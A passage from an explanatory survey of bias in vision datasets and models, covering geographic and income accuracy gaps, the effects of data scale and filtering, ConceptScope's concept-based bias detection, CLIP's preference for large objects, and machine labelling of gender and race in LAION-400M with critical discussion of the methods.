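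A direct test gave some support to texture as a cause. On low-income images with distinctive textures, a network trained to rely less on texture reached 29.3% top-5 accuracy, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary network. These images make up only about a tenth of the low-income group, so the gain raises the group's accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

Gustafson's team also examined other possible explanations. Image resolution had almost no correlation with accuracy, and the number of ImageNet training images per category had only a weak one. Annotators disagreed with 18.1% of the labels. When people from several countries reviewed these disputed labels, those from the photograph's own region rejected 49.1% and those from elsewhere rejected 46.8%. These similar rates suggest that regional differences in the meaning of words aren't the main problem. The review compared regions rather than incomes,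 so it doesn't rule out that labels based on an object's purpose are harder to match in poor homes.

Places also differ in which things are common. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, separate this from differences in appearance:

P(image, label) = P × P(object, given the label) × P(label)

A change in the first term is a "context shift", such as a different kind of street behind a shop. A change in the second is a "design shift", such as a differently shaped mailbox. A change in the third is a "prior shift", such as more monasteries in Asia and more baseball stadiums in the United States. The formula assumes that the background and the object vary independently for a given label. This is often untrue, since a one-burner stove, for example, is more likely to be in a small kitchen.

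Kalluri and his co-authors trained networks on Flickr images from the United States and tested them on images from the United States and Asia. They then repeated the comparison with the same mix of labels in both places.

| Task | Drop in accuracy in Asia | Drop with the same mix of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising places | 20.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Recognising objects | 19.4 points | 15.4 points |

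By this measure, differences in which things are common account for about a third of the drop for places and a fifth of the drop for objects. Kalluri and colleagues attribute the rest to context and design, which they illustrate with examples but don't measure separately. A network trained on Asian images of places scored 49.6% in Asia and 21.0% in the United States, so Asian images aren't simply harder.

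### Does general progress close the gap?

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested whether geographic gaps shrink as models improve, as they should if weak models were the only cause. The study covered 98 models, from early networks to versions of CLIP trained on two billion image and text pairs.

One study plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on other tests. A model that was 10 points better on ImageNet was typically about 14 points better on tests with drawings or unusual poses, but only about 5 points better on Dollar Street. The largest accuracy gap between any two regions on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, because accuracy rose almost twice as fast for European images as for African ones.

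The tripling is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that recognises almost nothing has almost no gap between regions. If accuracy rises from 10% to 40% in Europe and from 5% to 20% in Africa, the gap grows from 5 points to 20, although Europe's accuracy is still twice Africa's. The gap also grew much less between more typical models, from an average of 14.5 points for the ResNet family to 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE, Richards and colleagues found no clear relation between progress on ImageNet and the regional gap.

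Dollar Street's regions also differ in wealth. In the version Gustafson's team analysed, 55% of the African images came from low-income homes and none of the European images did. Comparing the two continents therefore partly means comparing poor homes with richer ones. GeoDE's contributors needed a phone that could run Appen's app, which probably excluded many of the poorest households. This may be why the best CLIP model had a regional gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street but only 6.5 on GeoDE.

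### Training on 100 billion pairs

Xiao Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested whether much more data would help. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), they collected 100 billion image and text pairs from the web and took random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion. They trained models of three sizes on each collection. Every model processed 100 billion examples, so those with less data saw the same pairs repeatedly. This kept the computing effort equal and changed only the variety of the data.

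The table shows the gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points. The groups are income levels for Dollar Street and regions for GeoDE.

| Test and model size | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, small | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Dollar Street, medium | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Dollar Street, large | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 |
| GeoDE, small | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
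| GeoDE, medium | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GeoDE, large | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Xiao Wang and colleagues conclude that more data reduces disparities. The small changes in the GeoDE figures support this conclusion, but the Dollar Street figures mostly don't. Even when trained on 100 billion image-text pairs, the largest model recognised only 34.1% of images from the poorest homes, compared with 66.1% from the richest.

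Even the improvement on GeoDE depends on how it is measured. The largest model was right on 93.6% of African images and 96.3% of European ones. When accuracy is this high everywhere, the gap in percentage points has to be small. But the model's error rate was about 1.7 times as high for African images as for European ones. For the CLIP model that Ramaswamy's team tested in 2023, the ratio was 1.5.

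The paper's strongest evidence for the value of scale comes from a different task, in which a model sees a few examples from each place and must then identify where a new picture was taken. On Dollar Street, the medium-sized model's accuracy at locating pictures rose from 35.9% with 10 billion pairs to 41.7% with 100 billion, while its accuracy at naming the objects fell slightly, from 51.9% to 51.0%. The extra data evidently contained more information about different places, but a model that gets better at locating pictures doesn't necessarily get better at recognising the objects in them.

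One reason for the limited effect may be that a larger random sample of the web has the same geographic mix as a smaller one. The number of African images grows, but the number of American images grows at the same rate. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) traced 48.0% of the images it studied from three other web-scale datasets to the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada.

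Scale did little to reduce gender bias either. Given only the labels "Male" and "Female", the models labeled random ImageNet pictures "Male" about 85% of the time, whichever collection they were trained on.

### Filtering and choosing the images

Many developers discard web images whose captions don't seem to match them. To test the effect of this, Xiao Wang's team used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs from the 100 billion. For comparison, they took 5 billion English pairs at random and selected another 5 billion with a filter of their own. The random sample lets them separate the effect of filtering from the effects of using less data and only English.

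Models trained on the CLIP-filtered pairs did best on standard tests such as ImageNet. On tests of cultural diversity, models trained on either filtered collection did worse than those trained on the random sample. This may be because the filter keeps pairs that CLIP can match easily, and CLIP is worse at recognising objects from poorer homes and from Africa. If so, the filter would discard some correctly captioned pictures because CLIP fails to recognise the objects in them. LAION-5B's builders used a similar filter, so the same may have happened there.

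Filtering doesn't always widen the gap, because its effect depends on what the filter is meant to select. Of the models that Richards and colleagues tested, DINOv2 had the smallest gap between Europe and Africa on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. This medium-sized model was trained on automatically selected data. It still had a large regional gap on Dollar Street.

Richards's team also retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network on Dollar Street images. Its regional gap on Dollar Street fell from 17.1 points to 5.5, and its average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%. Some of that improvement must come from learning Dollar Street's labels. But the gap on GeoDE also fell, from 4.9 points to 1.6, although the team hadn't trained it on any GeoDE images. A modest number of photographs from varied homes therefore did more to reduce this network's gaps than a hundredfold increase in web data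 did for Xiao Wang's models.

Developers who know where people will use a system can choose its training images for that place. Hulkund, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, *DataS3*. Its targets include Nigeria and Indonesia, the countries where models did worst on GeoDE's images. The hand-picked training set for Nigeria contains only the African images. Across five datasets, including some of wildlife and street trees, they found that training on well-chosen subsets could beat training on all the data by up to 51.3%. The automatic selection methods they tried generally failed to find such subsets, so someone still has to know which images are relevant and where they came from.

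## 2024 to 2026: finding object bias without hand-made labels

REVISE's object measurements rely on labels and bounding boxes, which web-scale datasets such as LAION-5B lack. Labeling billions of images by hand is impractical, so since 2024 researchers have used models in place of annotators.

### The guessing game on web images

Liu and He repeated Torralba and Efros's dataset-guessing game with six large, general datasets: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (from web pages), DataComp and LAION (both from Common Crawl), WIT (from Wikipedia) and ImageNet (from search engines). They trained a neural network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 new images from each.

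| Datasets in the game | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% | 33.3% |
| YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% | 33.3% |
| All six | 69.2% | 16.7% |

The network scored above 80% on 16 of the 20 possible sets of three datasets. It scored between 62.8% and 72.1% on the other four, which are the sets that include both DataComp and LAION. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset and guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so the network could probably barely tell DataComp from LAION. This suggests that much of what it recognises comes from where the builders got their images.

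Twenty machine-learning researchers did much worse at the game, averaging 45.4% accuracy on YFCC, CC and DataComp, even though they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

Liu and He degraded all the images in the same way before training, to check that the network wasn't just recognising image compression. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blurring and 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They also drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. The network could memorise small training sets, but on new images it did no better than guessing. The high scores therefore reflect real differences between the datasets.

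These differences also affect what a network learns. Liu and He trained networks on each dataset without labels and found that the network trained on a given dataset did best on that dataset's images. Training on a mixture of all six gave the best average error score, 1.87, only slightly better than the 1.91 from training on CC alone.

### What gives each dataset away

Liu and He showed that the datasets differ, but not how. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) looked for the differences by removing most of the information from each image and again training a classifier to identify which dataset it came from. They used YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained for less time, so their accuracy on the original images was 82.0% instead of Liu and He's 84.7%.

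| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth (how far away each point is) | 73.1% |
| Map colouring each pixel by type of object or surface | 69.8% |
| Machine-written paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Machine-written sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9% |
| List of objects only | about 52% |
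| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

A model given only a list of the objects in a picture is clearly better than guessing at identifying which dataset the picture came from, so the datasets differ in their objects. But it does only slightly better than a model given just the picture's average colour, and its advantage over guessing is a little over a third of that of a model given the full image.

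That may understate the role of objects. Zeng and colleagues used a simple statistical model for the lists but a neural network for the images, and the detectors that made the lists recognize only certain categories and make mistakes. LVIS, the dataset used to train the detector that drew the boxes, covers 1,203 categories.

Zeng and colleagues concluded from the high scores for outlines and depth that shapes and spatial layout vary considerably between the datasets. This is true, but the scores don't separate shape from content, because an outline is often enough to identify an object, such as a bicycle.

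The classifier may not need whole objects to tell the datasets apart. When the team cut each image into 16-by-16-pixel squares and shuffled the squares, accuracy stayed close to 82%. Each test shows that a cue is enough to distinguish the datasets, but not that the original classifier used it.

To find out which objects differ, the team ran existing recognition models on every image and calculated the share of each object's images that came from each dataset. They also fitted a model that predicts an image's dataset from the objects in it, and ranked the objects by their weight in that model. Traffic lights, clock towers and telephone poles pointed to YFCC, while dolls, rings, vases and blazers pointed to CC or DataComp. YFCC had the most kinds of object per image and DataComp the fewest.

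Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's filters caused its shortage. DataComp's builders kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, which often show a single object, and images that CLIP matched closely with their captions. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't compare DataComp with the images its builders discarded.

The bias can also appear in generated images. The team trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a classifier could tell which dataset a generated image came from 77.6% of the time. Enlarging a dataset with generated images may therefore add more of the same bias.

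This approach needs no annotations for the dataset under study, but it still depends on hand-made labels, because annotators labelled the images used to train the recognition models. Like the 2011 game, it also can't detect a shortage that all the datasets share.

### Splitting images into concepts

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) presents a method for finding skews within a single dataset. For example, about 75% of the images labelled "leatherback sea turtle" in ImageNet show a beach and only 15% are underwater, so a model could learn to associate the label with sand. The method needs a category label for each image, such as "sea turtle", but no labels for the beach or anything else in the picture.

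It starts with CLIP, which divides an image into small square patches and computes an embedding for each. These embeddings are hard to interpret because a single number in them may respond to several unrelated things. Choi and Lim separate these with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild the original from it:

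f(z) = ReLU(A × z)

rebuilt z = B × f(z)

Here z is the patch's embedding, A and B are tables of numbers that the network learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The list f(z) is typically 16 or 32 times as long as z. Training minimises

loss = (squared difference between z and rebuilt z) + λ × (sum of the entries in f(z))

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few entries, and λ sets the balance between them. (The published formula has z instead of f(z) in the second part, apparently by mistake, since training can't change z.) Because the network uses only a few entries per patch, each entry tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand or a turtle's shell. Choi and Lim call these entries concepts. They trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's images without the category labels.

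For each concept, GPT-4o writes a short description of what the images and regions with the highest values have in common. The descriptions are only for human readers and are not used in the calculations.

ConceptScope then sorts the concepts for each category into three types. Target concepts are needed to recognise the category, as a shell is for a sea turtle. Context concepts are everything else that may appear, such as sand, forest or water. Bias concepts are the context concepts that appear unusually strongly in that category.

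To identify target concepts, ConceptScope covers parts of each image and checks how well the rest matches the category's name. The match, M, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the picture and the name:

necessity = M(whole image) ÷ M(image without the concept)

sufficiency = M(concept alone) ÷ M(whole image)

Both are averaged over the category's images, and the alignment score is the average of the two. A concept counts as a target if its score is at least α standard deviations above the mean for that category, where the user sets α.

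Suppose a picture of a sea turtle on a beach has a match score of 0.30. Covering the shell lowers it to 0.20, and the shell alone scores 0.27. Covering the sand only lowers it to 0.29, and the sand alone scores 0.18.

| Concept | Necessity | Sufficiency | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.50 | 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Sand | 0.30 ÷ 0.29 = 1.03 | 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.82 |

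If the cut-off is 1.0, the shell is a target concept and the sand is context.

ConceptScope calculates a concept's strength in a category by averaging its value over all patches of all images in that category. It classifies a context concept as a bias if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the category's context concepts.

These rules use CLIP to determine what is essential to a sea turtle, but CLIP may have learned to associate turtles with beaches. If so, covering the sand would sharply lower the match, and the rules could count sand as a target concept, which would hide the bias. The rules are most likely to miss the strongest associations in this way.

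The rule for bias also compares a concept only with other concepts in the same category. If blurred backgrounds were common throughout a dataset, they could count as a bias in every category, even though they wouldn't help a model tell one category from another. Comparing each concept's strength across categories would avoid this.

### Checking the concepts against labels

Choi and Lim used six datasets that already had labels to test whether their concepts match what people see. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. For comparison, they had the models BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT write captions, and a language model judged whether each caption implied the label.

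| Type of label | ConceptScope | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The captions often used general words, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern, and so missed details that ConceptScope detected. But the comparison gave ConceptScope an advantage, because Choi and Lim used labelled training images to find the concept that best matched each label, with no similar step for the captions. Someone with an unlabelled dataset would have to pick out the right concept without labels.

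A second test used datasets with known biases, such as Waterbirds, in which the type of bird is linked to the background. For each known bias, ConceptScope had to find ten images that contained it. It was right every time on Waterbirds and CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces, but so were two earlier methods. On the harder NICO++ dataset, it was right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. ConceptScope also examines the images directly, whereas the earlier methods require training a classifier and studying its mistakes.

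Choi and Lim then looked for biases that nobody had labelled. They found that ImageNet's pictures of necklaces often include mannequins. A model trained on these pictures might be worse at recognizing a necklace lying on a table, or might report a necklace on a mannequin that isn't wearing one.

They also tested whether such patterns affect models by dividing ImageNet's test images according to whether the target and bias concepts were strong or weak, then running 34 existing models on them. The models generally did best when both concepts were strong and worst when both were weak. They did second best on images with a strong target concept and a weak bias concept, so unfamiliar surroundings seem to matter less than a poor view of the object. The groups may differ in other ways, though. A weak target concept can mean that the object is small or partly hidden, which would make it harder to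 recognise regardless of what the training images showed.

### Why CLIP favours large objects

In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured how much an object's size affects CLIP. They used 3D software to make about 190,000 images, each containing two to five objects, such as a toaster, a car and a hat. To test the effect of size, they made one object larger than the others and varied its position, so that a preference for the centre couldn't explain the result.

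They compared the embedding of each image with embeddings of pictures of single objects, and recorded the closest match. If size made no difference, the large object in a group of four would be the closest match 25% of the time. They repeated the test on real photographs from COCO.

| Model | Large object wins, computer-made images | Largest object wins, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 65% | 43% |
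| CLIP trained on LAION | 85% | 39% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85% | 37% |
| SigLIP (a similar model from Google) | 78% | 37% |

The large object won more often than chance would predict in every case, but the preference was much weaker in real photographs. The figures for the computer-made images may come from very small samples. Those for OpenAI's CLIP exactly match a sample of 23 in which the large object won 15 times and the others won 4, 2 and 2 times. If that was the whole sample, the large object's true share of wins could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 81%. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives 68% and 85% for two versions of OpenAI's model, so it is much more certain that the preference exists than how strong it is.

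A preference for large objects isn't always a fault. If an elephant fills most of a picture and a cup stands in one corner, a good summary should be mainly about the elephant. The preference becomes a problem when someone searches for cups, because the search may miss that picture.

Newer models that answer questions about images have similar trouble. *CIVET* (2025) found that shrinking objects lowered accuracy in most cases for every model it tested. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found weak results on small objects for all 15 models in its benchmark.

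Abbasi and colleagues attribute the preference for large objects in CLIP's image encoder mainly to the encoder's design. The encoder combines information from all patches, and a large object covers more of them. In 8,000 images with one large object and two small ones, the large object received more of the encoder's attention, which is the weight it gives each patch when summarising the image. They found the same preference in other models with this design.

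They also link the training data to a different preference in CLIP's text encoder. When a caption lists several objects, its embedding is closest to that of the object named first. To look for a cause, they randomly sampled 200,000 image-caption pairs from LAION. A language model identified the objects named in each caption, and other software outlined those objects in the image and measured their areas. In most cases, the largest object came early in the caption. CLIP could therefore have learned that the object named first is usually the largest in the image.

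They also tested versions of CLIP saved after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 billion training examples, and the preference for the first object grew steadily with more training. This fits their explanation, but also any other cause whose effect builds up during training.

Other researchers think captions affect the image encoder too. *Why Vision-Language Models Are Shortsighted*, from the Quebec AI institute Mila, attributes a bias towards early words and prominent objects to short captions. According to *DOS* (2025), more than 63% of the captions in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset, contain fewer than three phrases that name a thing. If a caption says only "a motorcycle", training does little to make CLIP represent the rider as well. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) gives an example in which CLIP responded strongly to a motorcycle,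 treated the person as part of it and barely detected the person when searching for one.

Both explanations may be right. Other models of the same design also favour large objects, which supports Abbasi's team, but those models may also have learned from skewed images. *Corner Cases* (2025) points out that photographers tend to put the subject in the centre, and that this bias is common in datasets like ImageNet. The best test would be to train two identical models on datasets that differ only in object size.

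The closest evidence comes from studies that trained existing models further. Han's team trained a recent model on 11,226 questions and answers about small objects, and it got better at answering such questions. The model's design is therefore not the whole explanation, although some of the improvement may come from learning the style of the questions.

Extra training can also make a model rely more on an object's size to judge its distance. Models might learn to do this if large objects in their training photographs were usually closer to the camera. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) tested for this by comparing scenes where size was a helpful clue with scenes where it was misleading. After extra training, one version of the model Molmo-7B reached an average accuracy of 80.1%, but the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of scene grew to 24.6 percentage points.

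The measurements Abbasi's team made on LAION are similar to REVISE's size measurement, but use software instead of annotators. With enough computing power, the same steps could produce size classes for a web-scale dataset, but only for objects that the captions mention. Captions tend to leave out small objects, so the results would probably overstate the size of the dataset's objects.

### Names and blind spots

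Each concept starts as an unnamed position in a long list of numbers. GPT-4o can name it quickly, but only from the images in which the concept is strongest, and these may not be typical. For example, Choi and Lim report that "bridegroom" in ImageNet is linked to East Asian cultural contexts. This is surprising because Shankar and colleagues traced only 1% of ImageNet's locatable images to China. The bridegroom category may be unusual, or the concept may be a broader one, such as embroidered clothing, that is strongest in East Asian images. Someone would have to look at a random sample of the bridegroom images to find out.

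ConceptScope also tends to overlook small things, because it averages each concept over the whole image. Its grid has 16 by 16 patches, or 256 in total. Suppose a handbag covers 4 patches in every image of a category, while a beach covers 128 patches in one image out of five. If both have a value of 10 wherever they appear, their strengths are

handbag = 10 × 4 ÷ 256 = 0.16

beach = 10 × 128 ÷ 256 × 0.2 = 1.0

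The beach looks more than six times as important as the handbag, although the handbag appears in five times as many images. Counting the images in which a concept appears anywhere would correct this, provided CLIP detects the object. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) reports that an object's size and position affect whether such models can detect it.

The autoencoder can't recover anything that CLIP's embeddings leave out. Choi and Lim suggest that this limit explains the low scores for textures and emotions. For unusual material such as medical scans, they recommend training a new autoencoder and perhaps replacing CLIP with a more suitable model.

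Everyday photographs pose a less obvious problem because CLIP is worse at recognising objects from Africa and from poor homes. ConceptScope may therefore divide European kitchens into many concepts but group very different African kitchens into one. The African pictures would then look less varied than they are, and the error would not be visible in the results.

A small hand-labelled sample can help catch objects that the automatic method misses. If people list everything they see in 200 random images, an object that appears in 2% of the dataset's images has a 98% chance of turning up at least once. If an object on their list matches none of the method's concepts, the method has probably missed it.

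## 2025 to 2026: labelling people in web-scale datasets by machine

Labelling the people in a web-scale dataset by hand is as impractical as labelling its objects by hand. For *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Leander Girrbach and four colleagues used models to label the people in a dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They then tested how well the dataset's skews predict the biases of models trained on it or on similar data.

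### From images to gender labels

LAION distributes links instead of images, and some links stop working, so the team used the 376 million image-text pairs it could still download in September 2022. The YOLO11 detector drew 276.8 million boxes around people, though an appendix gives 267.4 million without explaining the difference. A human checker looked at 200 of the images and judged the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

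The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, the limit it had chosen after its test with shrunken pictures. This removed 28% of the boxes, leaving 199.9 million in 107.5 million images. The results are therefore weak evidence about small figures in the background.

To label perceived gender, the team showed 3 million boxes to three vision-language models: InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6. Each model had to choose "female", "male", "mixed" (for a box containing both) or "unclear". All three gave the same answer for about 73% of the boxes. The team picked 25,000 boxes for each label, mostly from those with unanimous answers, and used 80% of them to train a classifier. The classifier then labelled all 199.9 million boxes. LLaVA almost never chose "mixed", so for that label the team replaced it with a fourth model and accepted some boxes on which only two of three models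 agreed.

The classifier was right on 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This likely overstates its accuracy, because the models had agreed on nearly all of these boxes, which were probably easier than average. On two other datasets with human gender labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%. Voting also can't correct a mistake that all the models share, such as treating short hair as a sign that someone is male.

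### Checking the labels against people

Two people labelled a sample of 648 images, chosen to cover all of the classifier's gender and race labels. They never labelled someone female when the classifier had labelled that person male, or the reverse. They disagreed with the classifier mostly about whether to assign a gender at all. When most of a person was hidden, the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing, while the two people answered "unclear". COCO's annotators seem to have similarly guessed gender from the surroundings.

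Labels for race or ethnicity are much less certain. Girrbach and colleagues used seven groups (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) plus "unclear". They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement, measured by κ, averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the human checkers and was 0.654 between the two checkers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If all eight labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, so the classifier and the checkers would have agreed on about 68% of the images, and the two checkers on about 70%.

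The classifier therefore agrees with people nearly as often as they agree with each other, but two people looking at the same photograph still disagree about three times in ten. They disagreed most about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. No classifier can resolve these disagreements, because a photograph often doesn't show which group a person belongs to.

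The choice of training examples is another problem. The team kept a picture only if its caption contained a matching keyword, such as a country's name, and all three models assigned it to the same group. These rules kept 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier was therefore trained on the small minority of "Latino" candidates that all three models labelled the same way, and it may miss many Latino people who look different.

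### Who appears, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Men make up roughly 55% of the people labelled male or female, a smaller share than in COCO (69%) or OpenImages (63%). The comparison is rough because the COCO and OpenImages figures count images instead of people and use different labelling rules.

White people are the largest group, with about 28% of the boxes. That is four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no race label. In tests, the classifier marked White people "unclear" more often than other groups, so their true share is probably higher. Girrbach's team got similar results for gender and race from CC12M, a separate collection of 12 million web images.

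The team then looked for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". For each group of people, it calculated

change = (group's share of images with crime words ÷ group's usual share) − 1

| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
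| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

If men's usual share is 55%, a rise of 57% would take it to about 86%. The comparison is with the dataset's own mix of people, so it can't show whether the dataset's picture of crime is distorted or accurate. A crime word in the caption also doesn't mean that the person in the image is a criminal. A caption with "arrest" may accompany a picture of a police officer or a victim, and some words on the list, such as "battery" and "conviction", have innocent meanings. Even so, a model trained on these pairs learns the association whatever its origin, and the tripling for Middle Eastern people is too large to attribute to a few ambiguous words.

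Captions for men are also more negative. With neutral captions excluded, a tool that scores the emotional tone of text rated 33% of the captions for men as negative and 21% of those for women. But a different tool found more hate speech in captions for women, much of it in sexual content. That tool was designed to find hatred of women and immigrants, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a more positive average tone doesn't show that a dataset treats women well.

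### Measuring which topics go with whom

To find subjects other than crime, the team had another model write a description of each person. It then used sparse autoencoders, the networks that ConceptScope uses to split images into concepts, to find recurring topics in these descriptions. It measured the link between a group of people and a topic by pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(group, topic) = log [P(group and topic) ÷ (P(group) × P(topic))]

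P(group and topic) is the share of descriptions that involve both. The product below the line is the share to expect if they were unrelated. Take 1,000 descriptions, of which 400 are of women and 100 mention flowers, with 60 in both sets. If gender and flowers were unrelated, 40 descriptions would be in both:

PMI(women, flowers) = log [0.06 ÷ (0.4 × 0.1)] = log 1.5 = 0.41

The remaining 40 descriptions with flowers are of men, compared with an expected 60, so the PMI for men is log(40/60), or −0.41, using natural logarithms throughout. A PMI of 0 means no relation. The ratio inside the logarithm, of observed to expected counts, is the one Know Your Data uses for pairs of words.

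Across the seven racial groups, the leading topics for men more often included sports such as ice hockey, soccer and martial arts, while those for women more often included cultural topics such as archaeology and traditional music. The leading topics included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers for White women; motor racing and management for White men; and firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men.

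PMI ignores how common a topic is, so rare topics can rank highly, and sepak takraw, a Southeast Asian ball game, is near the top for several groups. Some results are probably errors. "Curling" is the second-strongest topic for Black women, perhaps because the descriptions mention curly hair. The team couldn't explain "volcanic eruption", which came third. The model that wrote the descriptions may also have added stereotypes. It used crime words nearly three times as often for men as for women, though in no more than about 0.3% of descriptions for any group.

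### From the dataset to the models

With the labels, Girrbach and colleagues could compare a dataset's gender skew with that of models for thousands of words at once. They took lists of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M, which left 2,261 categories in the larger list. For each category, they collected the images that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, then calculated the share showing women.

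They measured CLIP's lean by comparing its embedding of the word with its embeddings of many pictures of women and men:

lean = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) ÷ standard deviation

This resembles an effect size, except that the standard deviation covers both groups of pictures together. The team gave two early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion prompts such as "a picture of a sailor", aiming for 100 usable images per category, and then calculated the share showing women.

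A straight line fitted the results fairly well. R² measures this fit as the share of the variation in one quantity that a line based on the other accounts for. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs of women and men the team used, and was highest with photographs from LAION itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Curved lines raised R² by only 0.01 to 0.03.

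According to the paper's summary, the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how well the dataset predicts differences between categories, not how much of the bias the data causes. Suppose women make up 30%, 40% and 50% of the images for three occupations, and a model draws women 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. R² is 100%, although the share of women is 20 percentage points lower in the model's images than in the dataset for every occupation.

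Something similar seems to happen in Stable Diffusion, which generated mostly men for many categories that show mostly women in LAION. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations in which women hold, on average, about half of US jobs. Men appeared in 77% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 81% from the later SDXL and 70% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL showed men in 69% of its pictures of hair stylists, although 92% of people in that occupation are women. These figures compare the models with the workforce, so they can't be used to tell how much of the gap was already in the training images.

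### Other explanations for the fit

A correlation doesn't establish that the images in LAION-400M caused the models' biases. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, yet LAION-400M's gender shares predicted their output about as well as they predicted CLIP's. The two LAION collections may be alike, or the same stereotypes may be common across most of the web, in which case LAION-400M might also predict the biases of a model trained on unrelated images. Stable Diffusion also encodes its prompts with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a private dataset.

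Models also assigned the gender labels in both sets of images being compared, those in LAION and those generated by Stable Diffusion. If the models tend to label a half-hidden figure in a nurse's uniform as female, they may do so in both sets, which would make the two look more alike than they are.

The fit was also weak for some smaller sets of words. Nearly all of 59 crime words were skewed towards men in both LAION and CLIP, but the size of a word's skew in LAION was a poor predictor of its size in CLIP. The team got no clear result for race because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

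Captions and prompts also differ in what they mention. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that LAION captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A prompt for "a mechanic", which gives no gender, therefore resembles the captions that usually accompany images of men.

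Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones. This apparent amplification disappeared when the comparison used only training images whose captions didn't mention gender, because women appeared in 10% of those too. Across 62 occupations, the average amplification was 12.6 percentage points when Seshadri's team used all captions, and 4.4 when it used only captions that didn't mention gender and resembled the prompts. The team left out occupations that leaned towards women in the data and men in the output, or the reverse, so the figures exclude some of the most striking changes. Girrbach's team used all captions, so the mismatch between captions and prompts probably affects its results too.

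### Changing the data and retraining

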